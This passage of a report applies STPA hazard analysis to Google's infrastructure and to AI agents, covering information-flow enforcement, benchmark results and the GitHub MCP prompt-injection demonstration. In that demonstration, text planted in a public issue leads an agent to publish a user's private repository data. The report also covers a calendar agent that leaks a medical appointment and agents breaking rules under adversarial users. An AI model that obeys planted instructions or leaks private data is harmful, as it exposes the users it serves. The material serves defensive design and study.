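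### Several weeks in which someone could have acted

If an engineer explains an outage as a chain of failures, the system has only two states. It works normally until the last failure, and then it is down. The change is usually too sudden for anyone to react. STAMP adds a hazard state between the two, in which a system can stay for a long time without harm. Falzone and Treynor Sloss count the weeks of waiting as a hazard state.

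This depends on how the analyst words the hazard. During the delay the service still had its old quota and ran normally, so "a service lacks the resources it needs" was not yet true. A better wording is "a service has, or is due to have, less quota than it needs". That covers the pending cut, and an engineer can write an alert for that condition.

The delay was a sensible safeguard, but it lacked observation of the process, one of Ashby's conditions for control. If Google had sent the service's owners the old quota, the new quota and the measured usage on the first day, they would have had weeks to object. Google could also have required an owner to approve any large cut to a critical service's quota, so that the old quota would have stayed in place if nobody responded.

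### What Google reports about cost and results

Google first used STPA in 2020, according to *STPA for Software Systems* (Klein, Holthaus and Barroso, 2025). Its site reliability engineers, who keep its services running, already balanced reliability against the pace of change by giving each service an "error budget", the amount of failure allowed before its developers had to stop releasing new features. For losses such as a privacy breach or destroyed data, the acceptable budget is zero, and Google wanted a way to find those problems before they happened.

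Two engineers ran a pilot part-time over five months. According to *STPA at Google*, a 2021 report by Falzone and John Thomas of MIT, finding the defects earlier "would likely have prevented at least 4 other major incidents" (quoted in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*). This is a judgement in hindsight, and Thomas also co-wrote the *STPA Handbook*. People who already know how a system failed can easily overestimate how clearly an analysis would have pointed to the failure. Hindsight is also a problem for the rightsizer example, because Falzone and Treynor Sloss say the feedback scenario "quickly jumped out" but don't say whether the analysts already knew about the outage.

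By late 2024 Google had analysed some of its most complex systems. Falzone and Treynor Sloss report that each analysis took engineer-weeks and that together they produced hundreds of scenarios, which Google addressed with quick fixes and planned redesign. Klein, Barroso and Holthaus (2026), in *STPA for Software Workshop*, write that Barroso, a Google reliability engineer, worked on dozens of critical internal systems over five years.

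An analysis that produces hundreds of scenarios in a few weeks is a good use of time if most of them are real. But some will turn out to be impossible or harmless. Google has not published how many did, or how often an analysed system later went down for a reason the analysts had missed. There is also no comparison group, such as similar systems that equally skilled engineers reviewed for the same number of hours without STPA.

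Predictions that engineers wrote down before an outage would be better evidence. Thomas, Klein and Holthaus (2026), in *STPA Hazard Analysis Practice*, say that STPA several times identified the critical flaws behind a major outage weeks before it happened. They don't name the outages or say how many other flaws the same analyses identified. If the claim is right, Google knew about those flaws and did not fix them in time.

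Engineers could measure false alarms directly by making a scenario happen under controlled conditions. This is close to chaos engineering, which deliberately disturbs a running system to test whether it can handle the disturbance. *The intersection of STAMP/STPA and Chaos Engineering*, a Google engineer's talk at the MIT STAMP Workshop (2026), proposes combining chaos engineering with STPA.

### The misnamed cities

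Google also uses CAST to investigate incidents. *The Case of the Misnamed Cities* (Barroso, 2025) compares CAST with the company's usual root cause analysis on one Google Maps incident.

Google imported a US Census dataset in which city names were correct in 44 states and wrong in six. Users on Reddit asked why the word "Balance" had appeared next to some cities. The dataset had passed Google's evaluation, so the company learned of the errors from users. An automated rollback then began to restore the old data while people corrected names by hand, and the two sets of fixes conflicted.

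The root cause analysis found two causes, an inadequate evaluation tool and an imperfect sample of states. The CAST analysis kept both and also examined why each group of people had acted as it did.

| Problem | Root cause analysis | CAST |
|---|---|---|
| The wrong names passed evaluation | The tool was inadequate and the sample of states was imperfect | Programme managers assumed the data was uniform across states. Google had never imported Census data with city information before, and the managers did not know that the tool's default checks did not suit it |
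| The rules for importing data were weak | Not among the causes | After earlier incidents, the managers had received only cursory feedback about rules that teams had not met |
| The fixes conflicted | Noted as something that went wrong, but absent from the improvement plan | Engineers expected the rollback to be slow and the programme managers to make quick manual fixes. Responsibility was spread thinly across teams that had changed over time |

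The CAST analysis also found that the growth of the datasets over the years had weakened controls across the whole structure, though those controls may once have been good enough. The improvement plan therefore covered incident response as well as the tool and the evaluation.

The second row concerns the root cause analyses themselves. If earlier reviews gave managers only cursory feedback about broken rules, the managers had little reason to think the rules needed work. An investigator can notice this by treating the review process as one of the feedback paths.

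Barroso concludes that CAST produced much better lessons and recommendations. The comparison somewhat favours CAST, because it covers one incident and CAST came second, after colleagues had established the technical facts. A root cause analysis can also examine teams and policies, and Google tells engineers who write up incidents to look for ways to prevent the whole class of incident. The root cause analysis in this case still left the conflicting fixes out of its plan. CAST makes such an omission harder because the investigator has to account for each controller in turn.

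### A fifth of an analysis

A full STPA is often too slow for a commercial software team. Jeffrey Snover, a senior Google engineer, called MIT's approach absolutist in a July 2025 episode of the Google SRE Prodcast, *The One with STPA, Jeffrey Snover, and Theo Klein*. The designers of a nuclear plant have to deal with every scenario, but Snover said this doesn't work for Google. Klein, a reliability engineer for Google Maps, said teams there usually complete about 20% of an STPA because by then they have found so much to fix.

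Klein's main example is a system for showing road closures on Google Maps. An outside supplier sends a file listing all current closures. When a new file arrives, a program compares it with the previous one and sends Google Maps the closures to add or remove. The developers had reviewed this design and were ready to go ahead when Klein asked them for an hour and a half.

The loss they considered was a map that sends drivers into a closed street, and the unsafe control action was the program not adding a closure that is in the file but missing from the map. Suppose the second file adds a closure on 25th Street, and the request to put it on the map fails, along with every retry. When the third file arrives, both files list 25th Street, so the program detects no change and never tries again. In the program's process model, the map matched the previous file, and the program had no feedback from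 the map to correct this. The revised control structure adds that feedback.

Klein and colleagues say that no component failed in this scenario. A request did fail, but some requests always fail in a large network, and the design had no way to recover when one did.

The first session turned up three flaws, and the developers asked for more. Five engineers eventually spent a combined total of about 27 hours, including time for fixes, and found seven flaws after examining roughly a fifth of the control structure. The fixes took little time because nobody had built the system yet and the team only had to rewrite the design document. Klein (2025), in *Mapping a Better Future with STPA*, estimates that the analysis saved months of rework. The design had just passed an ordinary design review, so the case comes close to a comparison between the two methods. But five engineers who spent another 27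 hours on it without STPA would probably have found something too.

Google made two other changes to the method. Its engineers don't rank scenarios by probability, because an accurate probability needs many past cases. Google SRE Prodcast describes how the Maps team instead considers how many ways a scenario could arise and, above all, how much effort it would take to prevent. In workshops, Google's engineers also plot each possible fix on a grid of effort against impact and start with the useful ones that take little effort. A team that works this way may put off a difficult fix for a serious hazard, which is reasonable for a map but would be a poor choice if the hazard could kill people.

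Google has also tried STPA on management. *STPA for program management* (Ram and Holthaus, 2025) examines a programme that selects training material on generative AI for the company's staff. Three people spent about 50 hours on the analysis over four months. They found, among other things, that the programme needed stronger support from leaders and better information about whether the training had any effect. Ram and Holthaus describe the result as accurate but "not exhaustive", and plan templates and shortcuts to make later analyses quicker.

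A team that makes these savings by stopping at a fifth can report what it found, but it knows little about the commands it didn't examine.

### What Google teaches its engineers

Google began training staff in STPA in 2021 with a class of 40. The instructors used standard examples such as the Mars Polar Lander, but engineers said they didn't see how these applied to pure software. Examples from Google's own systems worked better. Still, Holthaus reports that only about half the people registered for a three-day workshop turned up, and that most of those who came never tried STPA on their own systems. Google has since made short tutorials and begun work on a recorded course with templates, so that engineers can start alone and bring in an expert later.

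In March 2026, Thomas and two Google colleagues taught the method through a decision that reliability engineers often face. A new version of a service is causing errors, and the engineer on duty can roll back to the previous version. The unsafe control action is that the engineer does not roll back when the current version is harming customers. Participants fill in a template for each class of scenario, which makes them say whether the feedback was correct and whether the command arrived. Thomas and colleagues then suggest reasons:

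- Controller: the engineer sees the errors but decides that customers are unaffected because none have complained.
- Feedback: the monitoring relies on artificial test requests, and the fault affects a part of the service that those requests don't reach.
- Path of the command: a freeze on all changes to production blocks the rollback.
- Controlled process: the old version needs a database that no longer exists.

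In another scenario, a safeguard causes the problem. After an engineer makes an emergency repair by hand, the service detects that its state doesn't match its records and blocks the rollback to avoid overwriting the repair.

The instructors also ask teams what their system is for. Snover said teams often can't answer, and ranked this second, after broken feedback, among the problems Google finds. Without a stated goal, an analyst can't say which outcomes count as losses. Thomas and colleagues say the second edition of Google's book on site reliability engineering will have a chapter on STPA and CAST.

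### If the controller were an agent

Google's *AI in SRE* describes how the company is now building AI agents that respond to production problems by themselves, with strict limits on what they can execute. An agent in the rightsizer's position would face the same danger. If the tool it called to read the service's usage returned a figure that was too low, the agent would reason correctly from that figure to a harmful cut, and using a better model would not correct the figure.

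Unlike the rightsizer, a capable model might flag that a critical service appeared to need surprisingly little quota, and check a second source before acting. But it would need access to that source, and developers can't count on it to check every time. They would do better to have the quota system compare each proposed cut with a separate measurement of usage and reject any cut that would set the quota below that measurement.

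The delay is harder to copy. Google could hold a quota cut for a month because waiting only left some computing power idle. An agent trying to end an outage has minutes, so an engineer may not have time to read a notice and object. For actions that can't wait, engineers need an alert when the agent acts and a quick way to undo what it did.

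## A calendar agent with three tools: turning hazards into enforceable rules

Nobody can take back an email that a colleague has read, so an agent that sends email needs safeguards that work before the tool call goes out. In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) propose using STPA to find an agent's hazards, then turning the resulting requirements into rules that a program can check on every tool call.

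Their example is an agent that resolves conflicts in a user's calendar. It has three tools:

- list_events returns all events and their details.
- update_event changes the details of an event.
- send_email sends an email to an address.

The user adds an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease at noon the next day. This conflicts with a work meeting with Bob, so the agent offers to move the meeting to 3 p.m., and the user agrees. The agent then emails colleagues about the change and reveals the appointment. Nobody attacked the agent, and all three tools worked as designed. The user had agreed only to the new time, not to the wording of the email.

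A developer could have a second AI model check each outgoing email for sensitive details. Doshi and colleagues consider this too weak. The developer would have to anticipate the problem, and the second model might fail to flag an appointment's title as sensitive, or might block harmless emails. Doshi and colleagues want guarantees, and accept that an agent may become less autonomous and less useful as a result.

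### From stakeholders to specifications

The analysis starts with the people affected. The user is a direct stakeholder, and the other people at an event are indirect ones. The analyst lists what each of them values, inverts each value into a loss, and looks for behaviour that could cause the loss. For losses that matter enough, the analyst writes requirements and refines them into specifications precise enough for a program to check.

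| Step | The user | Other attendees |
|---|---|---|
| Value | Privacy | Timely communication |
| Loss | Private information leaks | News of a change arrives late |
| Behaviour | The agent puts private information in an email | The agent changes an event without telling them |
| Requirement | Notification emails contain only essential details of the event, and no private information (such as personal reasons for the change) unless the user authorises it | The agent promptly notifies all other attendees whenever it updates an event |
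| Specification | An event's details are private to people who are not attending it. Anything derived from them is at least as private. No email may contain data that is private to its recipient | One email to every attendee must directly follow each call to update_event |

The first specification limits where information can flow, and the second fixes the order of tool calls.

The specification uses the attendee list to decide what is private, because a program can't judge whether a detail is "private information" in the sense of the first requirement. Bob is not attending the medical appointment, so its title is private from him, whether or not anyone recognises it as embarrassing. This rule is stricter than the requirement in places. For example, it treats a public holiday in the user's calendar as private if the entry has no other attendees.

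### How information flow control works

The usual way to limit a program is access control, which allows or denies its use of a resource. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes access control as a gate and contrasts it with information flow control, which labels data and tracks the labels as the data moves. The calendar agent needs both list_events and send_email, so access control would allow both calls, but the harm comes from data passing from list_events to send_email.

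Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, a study from Microsoft, use two kinds of label. A confidentiality label lists the people who may read a piece of data. When a program combines two pieces, only people who may read both may read the result:

readers(x and y together) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

An integrity label marks data as trusted or untrusted, and combined data is trusted only if every part is trusted. Before each tool call, a program checks the labels against a policy. Under one policy, the agent may send data only if every recipient is permitted to read it. Under another, the agent may take a consequential action only if it chose that action based on trusted data.

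In the calendar example, only the user may read the medical appointment, while the user and Bob may read the meeting. The agent calls list_events and reads both events. The label on its context (everything the model has read so far) becomes {user} ∩ {user, Bob} = {user}. Bob is not in that set, so the program blocks the email to him.

The program would also block an email that said only "Can we meet at 3?" *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) explains that nobody can yet reliably trace which inputs a language model used to produce a given output, so a cautious system has to assume that it used all of them. The assumption is correct here because the agent chose 3 p.m. to avoid the private appointment at noon. Read strictly, the first specification therefore forbids the email that the second requires, unless the user authorises it.

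FIDES, a system by Costa and colleagues, reduces this problem by storing restricted data in named variables and showing only the names to the model that plans the agent's actions. If the planning model needs information about the hidden text, it can query a second, isolated model that has no tools. A developer can limit the answer to yes or no, which leaves little room for an attacker's instructions or leaked details.

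In the calendar example, the planner might see that an event fills the hour from noon but not what the event is. It could then reschedule the meeting without reading the event's title. This works only if someone has decided that colleagues may learn when the user is busy. Even then, Bob can infer that something more important came up. FIDES controls direct flows of data but not what an observer can infer from the agent's choice of actions. Costa and colleagues note that blocking those inferences too would rule out nearly every outgoing call once the agent had read anything confidential.

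### Four kinds of rule

Doshi and colleagues sort rules into four kinds, so that a developer can decide how much freedom to give the agent in each situation.

| Kind of rule | Effect | Calendar example |
|---|---|---|
| Block | The program refuses the call | Private data may not go into an email |
| Require | The agent must make the call | An email to each attendee must follow an update |
| Allow | The call goes ahead without a question to the user | The first notice to each attendee after an update needs no confirmation |
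| Ask the user | The call waits for an answer | The user must confirm before an email includes private information |

Blocking all emails once the agent has called list_events would stop it from ever sending the notices that the second specification requires, because it has to look at the calendar to find a conflict. Doshi and colleagues suggest looser rules, such as hiding unrelated events before the agent writes the email, allowing emails that follow an approved template, or asking the user only about recipients outside the company. They want to keep questions rare because people who see too many stop reading them before clicking "yes".

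A program separate from the model has to apply these rules, because the model may not follow a rule that is only written into its instructions. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She et al., 2026) measured how often this happens in agents built on GPT-4o and GPT-5. Three of the researchers behind the calendar example also worked on this study. Depending on the test, between 20% and 78% of runs broke at least one rule that a program could have enforced. The highest figure came from tests in which simulated users tried to make the agent break the rules. GPT-5 did better than GPT-4o, but it still broke rules in 20% of runs on a set of airline tasks, compared with 52% for GPT-4o.

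In a control structure, the enforcing program is another controller, placed between the agent and its tools. It can refuse a call but can't make the model issue one. To enforce a "require" rule, it would have to refuse all other calls until the agent had sent the emails, or send a standard notice itself.

Doshi and colleagues had only planned such a program, but others have since built similar ones. The engine in *Sapien* (2026) generates rules from the user's task and compiles them into an automaton, a simple machine that tracks what has happened and what may happen next. When the engine refuses a call, it reports which argument broke which condition so the agent can try something else.

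### Labels that a program can rely on

A program can't enforce rules about private data unless it can tell which data is private, and MCP currently gives it little help. A tool's developer can add four optional hints about whether the tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is harmless, and whether it deals with the outside world. A Model Context Protocol (2026) blog post warns that a server could describe a tool as read-only even though it deletes files. It advises developers who need a guarantee to use network controls or isolation.

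Doshi and colleagues would replace the optional hints with compulsory labels. At a minimum, these would cover:

- capability: whether a tool can read, write or execute;
- confidentiality: whether the data is sensitive;
- trust: whether anyone has verified the tool's output.

A developer could block any flow of data marked "private" to a tool marked "external_write". A label may also be "unsure", in which case the program asks the user.

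The labels need to be detailed enough to distinguish one event from another. If a developer marks list_events as private, every event it returns becomes private, including the meeting Bob is attending. *Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows* (Ntousakis, 2026), a master's thesis at Brown University, describes the same difficulty with a GitHub tool that reads both public and private code repositories. Either the tool must return a label with each result, or the developer must split it into two tools. The calendar is easier because the calendar service already stores each event's attendees and can work out the label from them.

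Ntousakis built a gateway called SAMOS that all MCP calls pass through, with each tool labelled as high or low in confidentiality. The design is close to what Doshi and colleagues proposed. In a case study, SAMOS stopped a known attack in which text in a public repository led an agent to publish private data. However, the thesis covers only one attack and does not measure how much ordinary work the gateway would block. Developers or administrators also have to write the labels by hand.

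The labels are the enforcing program's process model. If a label is wrong, the program will follow its rules correctly and still let private data out, much as Google's quota rightsizer followed its rules and starved a critical service of quota. Doshi and colleagues think a company can probably trust the labels on its own tools. For outside tools, they suggest using only trusted vendors or having someone certify the labels first. GitHub and OpenAI have drafted an MCP extension for trust and sensitivity labels, but a label from a dishonest server would be no more reliable than today's hints.

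### What the Alloy check showed

Doshi and colleagues tested their idea on a formal model written in Alloy, a language for describing a design in logic. Its companion program, the Alloy Analyzer, searches for sequences of events in which the design breaks a stated condition.

The model contains the agent's steps, the tools, and the messages between them, with confidentiality and integrity labels on each. It represents hazards as true-or-false conditions. For example, private_leak is true if private data reaches a tool not authorised to receive it. It represents safeguards as steps that must occur at certain points, such as a user's confirmation before data goes to an untrusted destination.

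The Analyzer runs a bounded search, trying every possible sequence up to a set size. With a limit of five steps, for example, it would miss a leak that takes six. Doshi and colleagues do not give the limit they used. Designers often accept such limits because many design errors show up in small examples, but a bounded search is weaker than a proof that covers sequences of every length.

Without the rules, the Analyzer quickly found violations, including private data in an email to an outsider, but it found none once the rules were added. It still found useful sequences, so the rules weren't preventing leaks simply by blocking every call. In one such sequence, someone creates an event, the agent reschedules it, and the participants get an email with nothing private in it.

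The check supports the logic of the rules if the labels are right. It involved no language model and no real email, so it can't show how often an agent would finish its work under these rules. It also can't reveal hazards that nobody wrote down as conditions.

### An illustration: applying the four types to the calendar agent

Doshi and colleagues' adapted version of STPA goes from stakeholders to requirements without a control structure or a list of unsafe control actions. Both can be produced for an agent this small. The hazards and entries below were invented for this report as an illustration.

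The user is at the top of the control structure, the agent is below, and the calendar and email services are at the bottom. The user edits the calendar and answers the agent's questions. The agent commands the two services and learns about the calendar through list_events. It can email other attendees but has no tool for reading their replies. Doshi and colleagues suggest that an agent is useful here because it can negotiate by email, but if this agent proposed 3 p.m. to Bob, it couldn't read his refusal.

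Three hazards cover the main concerns:

- H-1: Someone has received private details of an event they are not attending.
- H-2: An attendee believes that an event is at a different time or place from the one in the calendar.
- H-3: An event is at a time when someone it needs can't attend.

Like issue_refund, both calls end at once, so only three of the four types apply.

| Type | Unsafe control action | Do the two specifications cover it? |
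|---|---|---|
| Not given | The agent does not call update_event when two events that the user must attend overlap [H-3] | No |
| Not given | The agent does not call send_email after changing the time of an event [H-2] | Yes, the second |
| Given wrongly | The agent calls update_event to move a meeting to a time when an essential attendee is busy [H-3] | No |
| Given wrongly | The agent calls send_email with details of an event that the recipient is not attending [H-1] | Yes, the first |
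| Given wrongly | The agent calls send_email with a time that differs from the calendar [H-2] | No |
| Wrong time or order | The agent calls update_event so close to the start of a meeting that attendees will not see the notice in time [H-2] | No |
| Wrong time or order | The agent calls send_email before the calendar service has accepted the change [H-2] | No |

The two specifications cover two of the seven entries. Doshi and colleagues offer them only as examples, and mention elsewhere that the agent might move a high-priority meeting or overwrite a critical event. But their shortened method gives an analyst no systematic way to notice that these cases lack a rule.

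The last entry also shows a flaw in the second specification, which requires emails after every call to update_event, even one that fails. If the calendar service rejects the change, the agent must still announce it, and Bob will turn up at the wrong time. An Alloy model would reveal this only if its designers had included failed updates. The specification should require the emails only after the calendar service confirms the change. The system in *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) handles the order of calls this way, counting a call as done only when the tool reports success.

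Some of the other gaps need only simple checks. The calendar service could reject a time when an essential attendee is busy, and an email template could take the time directly from the calendar instead of from the model.

Filling in such a table by hand becomes tedious as the number of tools grows. The software in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) creates one slot for each combination of controller, control action and type, and has a language model propose the contents. An engineer still has to judge the results. Hong and colleagues used an automated STPA tool on an agent for medical records and got 5,138 candidate requirements. They took a random 4% of these, had a model merge the overlapping ones, and sampled again, which left 38 to study. They wanted a varied set of rules for research, but a hospital that discarded most of its candidates at random could lose an important one.

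### What enforcement costs

Costa and colleagues measured the effect of flow rules on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks. It contains 97 tasks for the agent and 36 attacks that use prompt injection. The attacks succeeded 152 times against a basic agent running on GPT-4o, and never when a program enforced the rules. The rules also stopped the agent from finishing many ordinary tasks. These are the percentages completed with no attack under way, averaged over five runs:

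| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no rules enforced | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Basic, rules enforced | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, rules enforced | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

Hiding data recovered much of the loss in three of the four settings. It made travel tasks harder because GPT-4o often handled the variables badly. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks. Some other failures were intentional, because many banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which a rule against acting on untrusted data forbids.

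The perfect record against attacks is less impressive than it looks, because Costa and colleagues marked a data field as untrusted if any attack in the AgentDojo benchmark used it. A company would have to choose its labels without knowing where an attack will come from. The attacks are also dated, and Kravchenko and colleagues left AgentDojo out of their own tests because current models resist its injections without any added defence.

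Completion rates may also exaggerate the cost. In practice, many agents without flow rules ask a person to approve every consequential action. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, therefore counted how many AgentDojo tasks an agent could finish with no approvals at all. Using OpenAI's o3-mini, they got these results:

| Agent | Tasks finished without approval |
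|---|---|
| Basic, asks about every consequential action | 24.3% |
| Basic, asks only when a call breaks a flow rule | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 50.1% |
| Prudentia, which also tells the model what the rules are | 59.1% |

Measured this way, the rules give an agent more independence, because a person no longer has to approve calls that the program can verify are safe. Prudentia improves on FIDES by letting the model plan around the rules. It can also ask the user to vouch for a document once, instead of approving ten actions based on it. But Kolluri and colleagues point out that flow rules can replace approval only as a defence against attacks. A person may still need to catch the model's own mistakes. For example, a flow rule would stop the calendar agent from revealing the appointment, but not from moving the wrong meeting.

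Kravchenko and colleagues, whose corresponding author works at the software vendor Archestra, looked at what happens after a refusal. In an ordinary flow-control system, an agent that reads one untrusted page may lose access to some of its tools for the rest of the task. APPA lets the agent continue by seeking approval for one exact call, or by opening a temporary branch that reads the untrusted page and returns only something limited, such as a number or a choice from a fixed list.

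The evaluation of APPA covered 6,600 simulated episodes on three recent models. In the 1,320 episodes that APPA guarded, no attack succeeded, and the agents completed between 64.2% and 91% of tasks, depending on the model and the test. On a set of 20 multi-step office tasks, an agent using GPT-5.6 Luna completed 87% to 89%. Completion fell to 35.0% without the suggested ways to continue and to 56.5% without the branches. The episodes repeat only 44 different tasks, and the results depend on every tool's declaration being accurate.

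Kravchenko and colleagues also set up two versions of FIDES for the same office tasks, with policies that had no rules about exact recipients or the order of steps. Attacks succeeded in 26% to 35% of the episodes. A competitor chose the policies, so the results are weak evidence of how good FIDES could be, but they do show that reliable enforcement can't make up for a hazard missing from the analysis.

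Other researchers try to make the labels less restrictive. *Sightline* (2026) describes a method for estimating which inputs influenced a tool call, so that the call needs only those inputs' labels. The method blocked all 34 attack calls in a test, but its estimates can be wrong. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) deals with privacy, the main concern in the calendar example. In its design, a separate model compares the agent's proposed output with the protected records and releases it only if the two are unrelated. That could allow more harmless emails, but the guarantee again depends on a model's judgement.

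### How often an agent needs flow rules

Most rules may not need such complex controls. Hong and colleagues examined 126 requirements for three agents: an airline's customer service agent, a voice assistant in a car, and an assistant for medical records. A program could enforce 93 of them, or 74%. Only five of those needed flow control or rules about the order of calls. Simpler checks, such as confirming that a ticket belongs to the customer before cancelling it, were enough for the rest.

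These checks did not make the agents less useful. With GPT-5, the share of tasks completed at the first attempt rose from 68% to 70% for the airline, from 59% to 72% for the car, and from 59% to 67% for medical records. The airline difference could easily be chance, but there was no sign of a loss. Hong and colleagues think a refusal helps because the agent can learn from the error message what was wrong and try again.

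Violations of the enforced rules fell to zero, but only because the program rejects any call that breaks one. That guarantee depends on where the program gets its data. In the airline test, the program checks ticket ownership against a customer number that the model supplies. The model could mistakenly supply the owner's number when someone else makes the request. A real airline should therefore take the number from the customer's login.

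A program could not enforce the other 33 requirements. Some concerned tone, invented facts or common sense. For example, one rule prohibited offering compensation unless the customer explicitly asked for it. A developer could make that rule checkable by blocking compensation until the customer types the exact word "compensation", but this would frustrate customers who phrase the request differently.

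All these results come from agents with narrow jobs. Doshi and colleagues limit their proposal to such agents because developers can't write precise rules for an agent that might do anything. Hong and colleagues found the same pattern in a review of 80 safety and security benchmarks for agents. Five of the 25 benchmarks for specialised agents had checkable rules that applied across all tasks, while none of the 55 for general-purpose agents did.

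## A drone-swarm agent in a wargame: hazards that arrive through inputs

The calendar agent revealed a medical appointment without anyone trying to make it. But agents also read material written by strangers, some of whom want the agents to cause harm. STPA-Sec, which William Young and Nancy Leveson introduced in 2013, extends STPA to cover deliberate attacks as well as accidents.

### Losses first, attackers later

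The first three steps of STPA-Sec are the same as in ordinary STPA. The analyst considers attackers only in the last step, by asking how someone could deliberately cause each unsafe control action. Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham (2026) explain in *Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems* that one analysis can cover both accidents and attacks because they arise from the same design flaws and differ mainly in whether someone intended the harm. Fixing a flaw may therefore prevent both.

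In the Warsaw accident, a wet runway caused misleading signals, which led the A320's software to block reverse thrust. A saboteur who forged those signals would have produced the same unsafe control action. Letting the pilots override the software on the ground would have helped in either case.

Some fixes work only against accidents. For example, a second sensor protects against a random fault because two sensors rarely fail in the same way at the same time, but an attacker who can deceive one sensor may be able to deceive both.

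Security teams often work in the other direction, starting with who might attack and how. In *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, Comer and Young (2026) call this approach "tactics". They call starting with goals and losses "strategy", and use it to plan how to protect an AI data centre from a hostile state. In their view, starting with threats mostly helps a team assess design choices, while starting with losses helps it make them. The list of losses is also short, and it stays the same when someone invents a new attack. But how strong the defences need to be depends on the attacker, and Comer and Young specify theirs at the outset.

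*Data-flow-based adaption of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* criticises the method for neglecting security problems that are not safety problems, such as keeping data confidential. Stakeholders can, however, list leaked data as a loss. The criticism is fairer of the control structure, which shows who commands whom but not where private data could end up. An analyst worried about leaks may need to trace the data separately, as information flow control does.

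### Hostile inputs as false feedback

An attacker could break into a controller, block its commands or damage the process it controls. Tampering with feedback often takes less access, because other people can change what sensors and agents observe. In the refund example, the customer only had to paste a fake warehouse notice into the chat.

False feedback from an attacker corrupts the controller's process model, just as false feedback from a faulty sensor would. The analyst can therefore look for attacks in the same place as accidents, by asking who could alter each piece of feedback.

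Machine learning gives attackers more ways to do this. They can design a visual pattern that makes an image classifier misidentify whatever carries it. They can also corrupt a model's training data, so that the model may misread feedback during use even when the feedback is accurate.

### When commands and data arrive in the same text

In most control loops, commands and feedback use separate channels, which limits what false feedback can do. False temperature readings, for example, can only make a thermostat switch the boiler on or off. A language model receives commands and feedback as one text, so feedback can change what the agent is trying to do. An attacker can therefore try to make the agent take any action its tool access allows.

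The fake warehouse notice contained a claim that the parcel had arrived and an instruction to refund the order. The claim corrupted the agent's process model, and the developer can defend against that by checking with the warehouse. The instruction is neither true nor false, so the developer can't check it and has to limit what the agent can do if it obeys.

SQL injection, an older attack, also works by mixing commands with data. An attacker types a database command into a web form, and a badly written program runs it. Programmers can prevent this by having the program send its own command and the user's text to the database separately.

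The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warns against expecting a similar fix for language models. Its post *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* compares them to a "confused deputy", a program tricked into using its privileges for someone who lacks them. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but the NCSC calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises developers to reduce the likelihood and impact of an attack. A language model may be the wrong choice for a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk.

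Newer models resist many known attacks, as Kravchenko and colleagues found with the injections in AgentDojo. This makes a successful attack less likely, but an attacker can keep trying new wording. An analyst should therefore treat everyone who can write text the agent reads as a possible controller, and ask what each could make the agent do.

### The GitHub case

In May 2025, two researchers at the security company Invariant Labs demonstrated an attack on an agent connected to GitHub, a service that stores code (*GitHub MCP Exploited*, 2025). In the demonstration, a user has one public repository and several private ones, and connects an agent to them through GitHub's official MCP server. Anyone can post a bug report or suggestion, called an issue, on the public repository. The researchers posted an issue containing instructions for an agent.

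The user then asked the agent to look at the open issues. The agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus, read the planted text and followed its instructions. It opened the private repositories and published details from them in the public one, including the user's salary and plans to move to another continent. The researchers had set up the repositories for the demonstration.

All the tools worked as designed. Invariant Labs found no flaw in the server's code and concluded that GitHub could not solve the problem by changing the server alone. heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explains that the agent could reach the private repositories because the server acts through the user's account.

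In STPA terms, the agent's unsafe control action is publishing text from a private repository in a public one. The user was a controller who could have stopped it. The program, Claude Desktop, asks for confirmation of each tool call by default, but many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching. Even a user who kept the confirmations on would have had to notice the private information in one call among a series of ordinary ones.

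In his blog post about the case, *GitHub MCP Exploited*, the developer Simon Willison calls the combination behind the leak the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions, and a way to send information out. Removing any of the three would have prevented this leak, but it might not prevent other harm, since an agent with no private data could still follow an instruction to delete something.

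Invariant Labs recommends giving an agent access only to the repositories it needs, and suggests having a program limit each session to one repository. That limit would also block legitimate work that involves two repositories. Invariant Labs sells software for enforcing such rules, but its argument doesn't depend on its product. The researchers used a recent model with extensive safety training and concluded that a model's training can't anticipate the security needs of every system that uses it.

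### Testing the model or testing the system

Organisations often look for such weaknesses with a red team, a group that plays the attacker. In *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) argue that red teams for AI focus too much on the model and too little on the software around it, although real attackers take whichever route is easiest. They cite a review of 99 papers on AI red teams and 69 on conventional cybersecurity red teams. All the AI teams attacked an AI component, but none reported scanning the wider system for weaknesses. None of the cybersecurity teams attacked an AI component.

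Sinha and several colleagues work at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute (SEI), which the US Defense Department funds. The institute had already tried using STPA to decide what to test. *Using System Theoretic Process Analysis to Advance Safety in LLM-enabled Software Systems* (Schulker, 2024) analysed a proposed system for answering questions about military planning orders, which can each run to more than 100 pages. It listed 17 unsafe control actions. Some involved the language model, such as giving a false answer, and others involved the part that finds relevant documents or the person meant to check the answers.

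Schulker then compared this list with the measurements available in research on language models. Some kinds were irrelevant to the losses that mattered. For security problems, such as giving information to someone who shouldn't have it, Schulker found nothing helpful in the research. That was in January 2024, and benchmarks such as AgentDojo have since filled part of the gap.

### The two teams

Both the defenders and the attackers used system theory in the SEI's wargame, which Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham presented in March 2026. In the scenario, a swarm of drones watches the perimeter of a military base. One human operator tells an AI agent what the swarm should do. The agent sends mission commands through a tool server to a flight control system, which steers the drones. A computer vision model detects people and objects in the sensor data, and the operator receives status reports and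 alerts.

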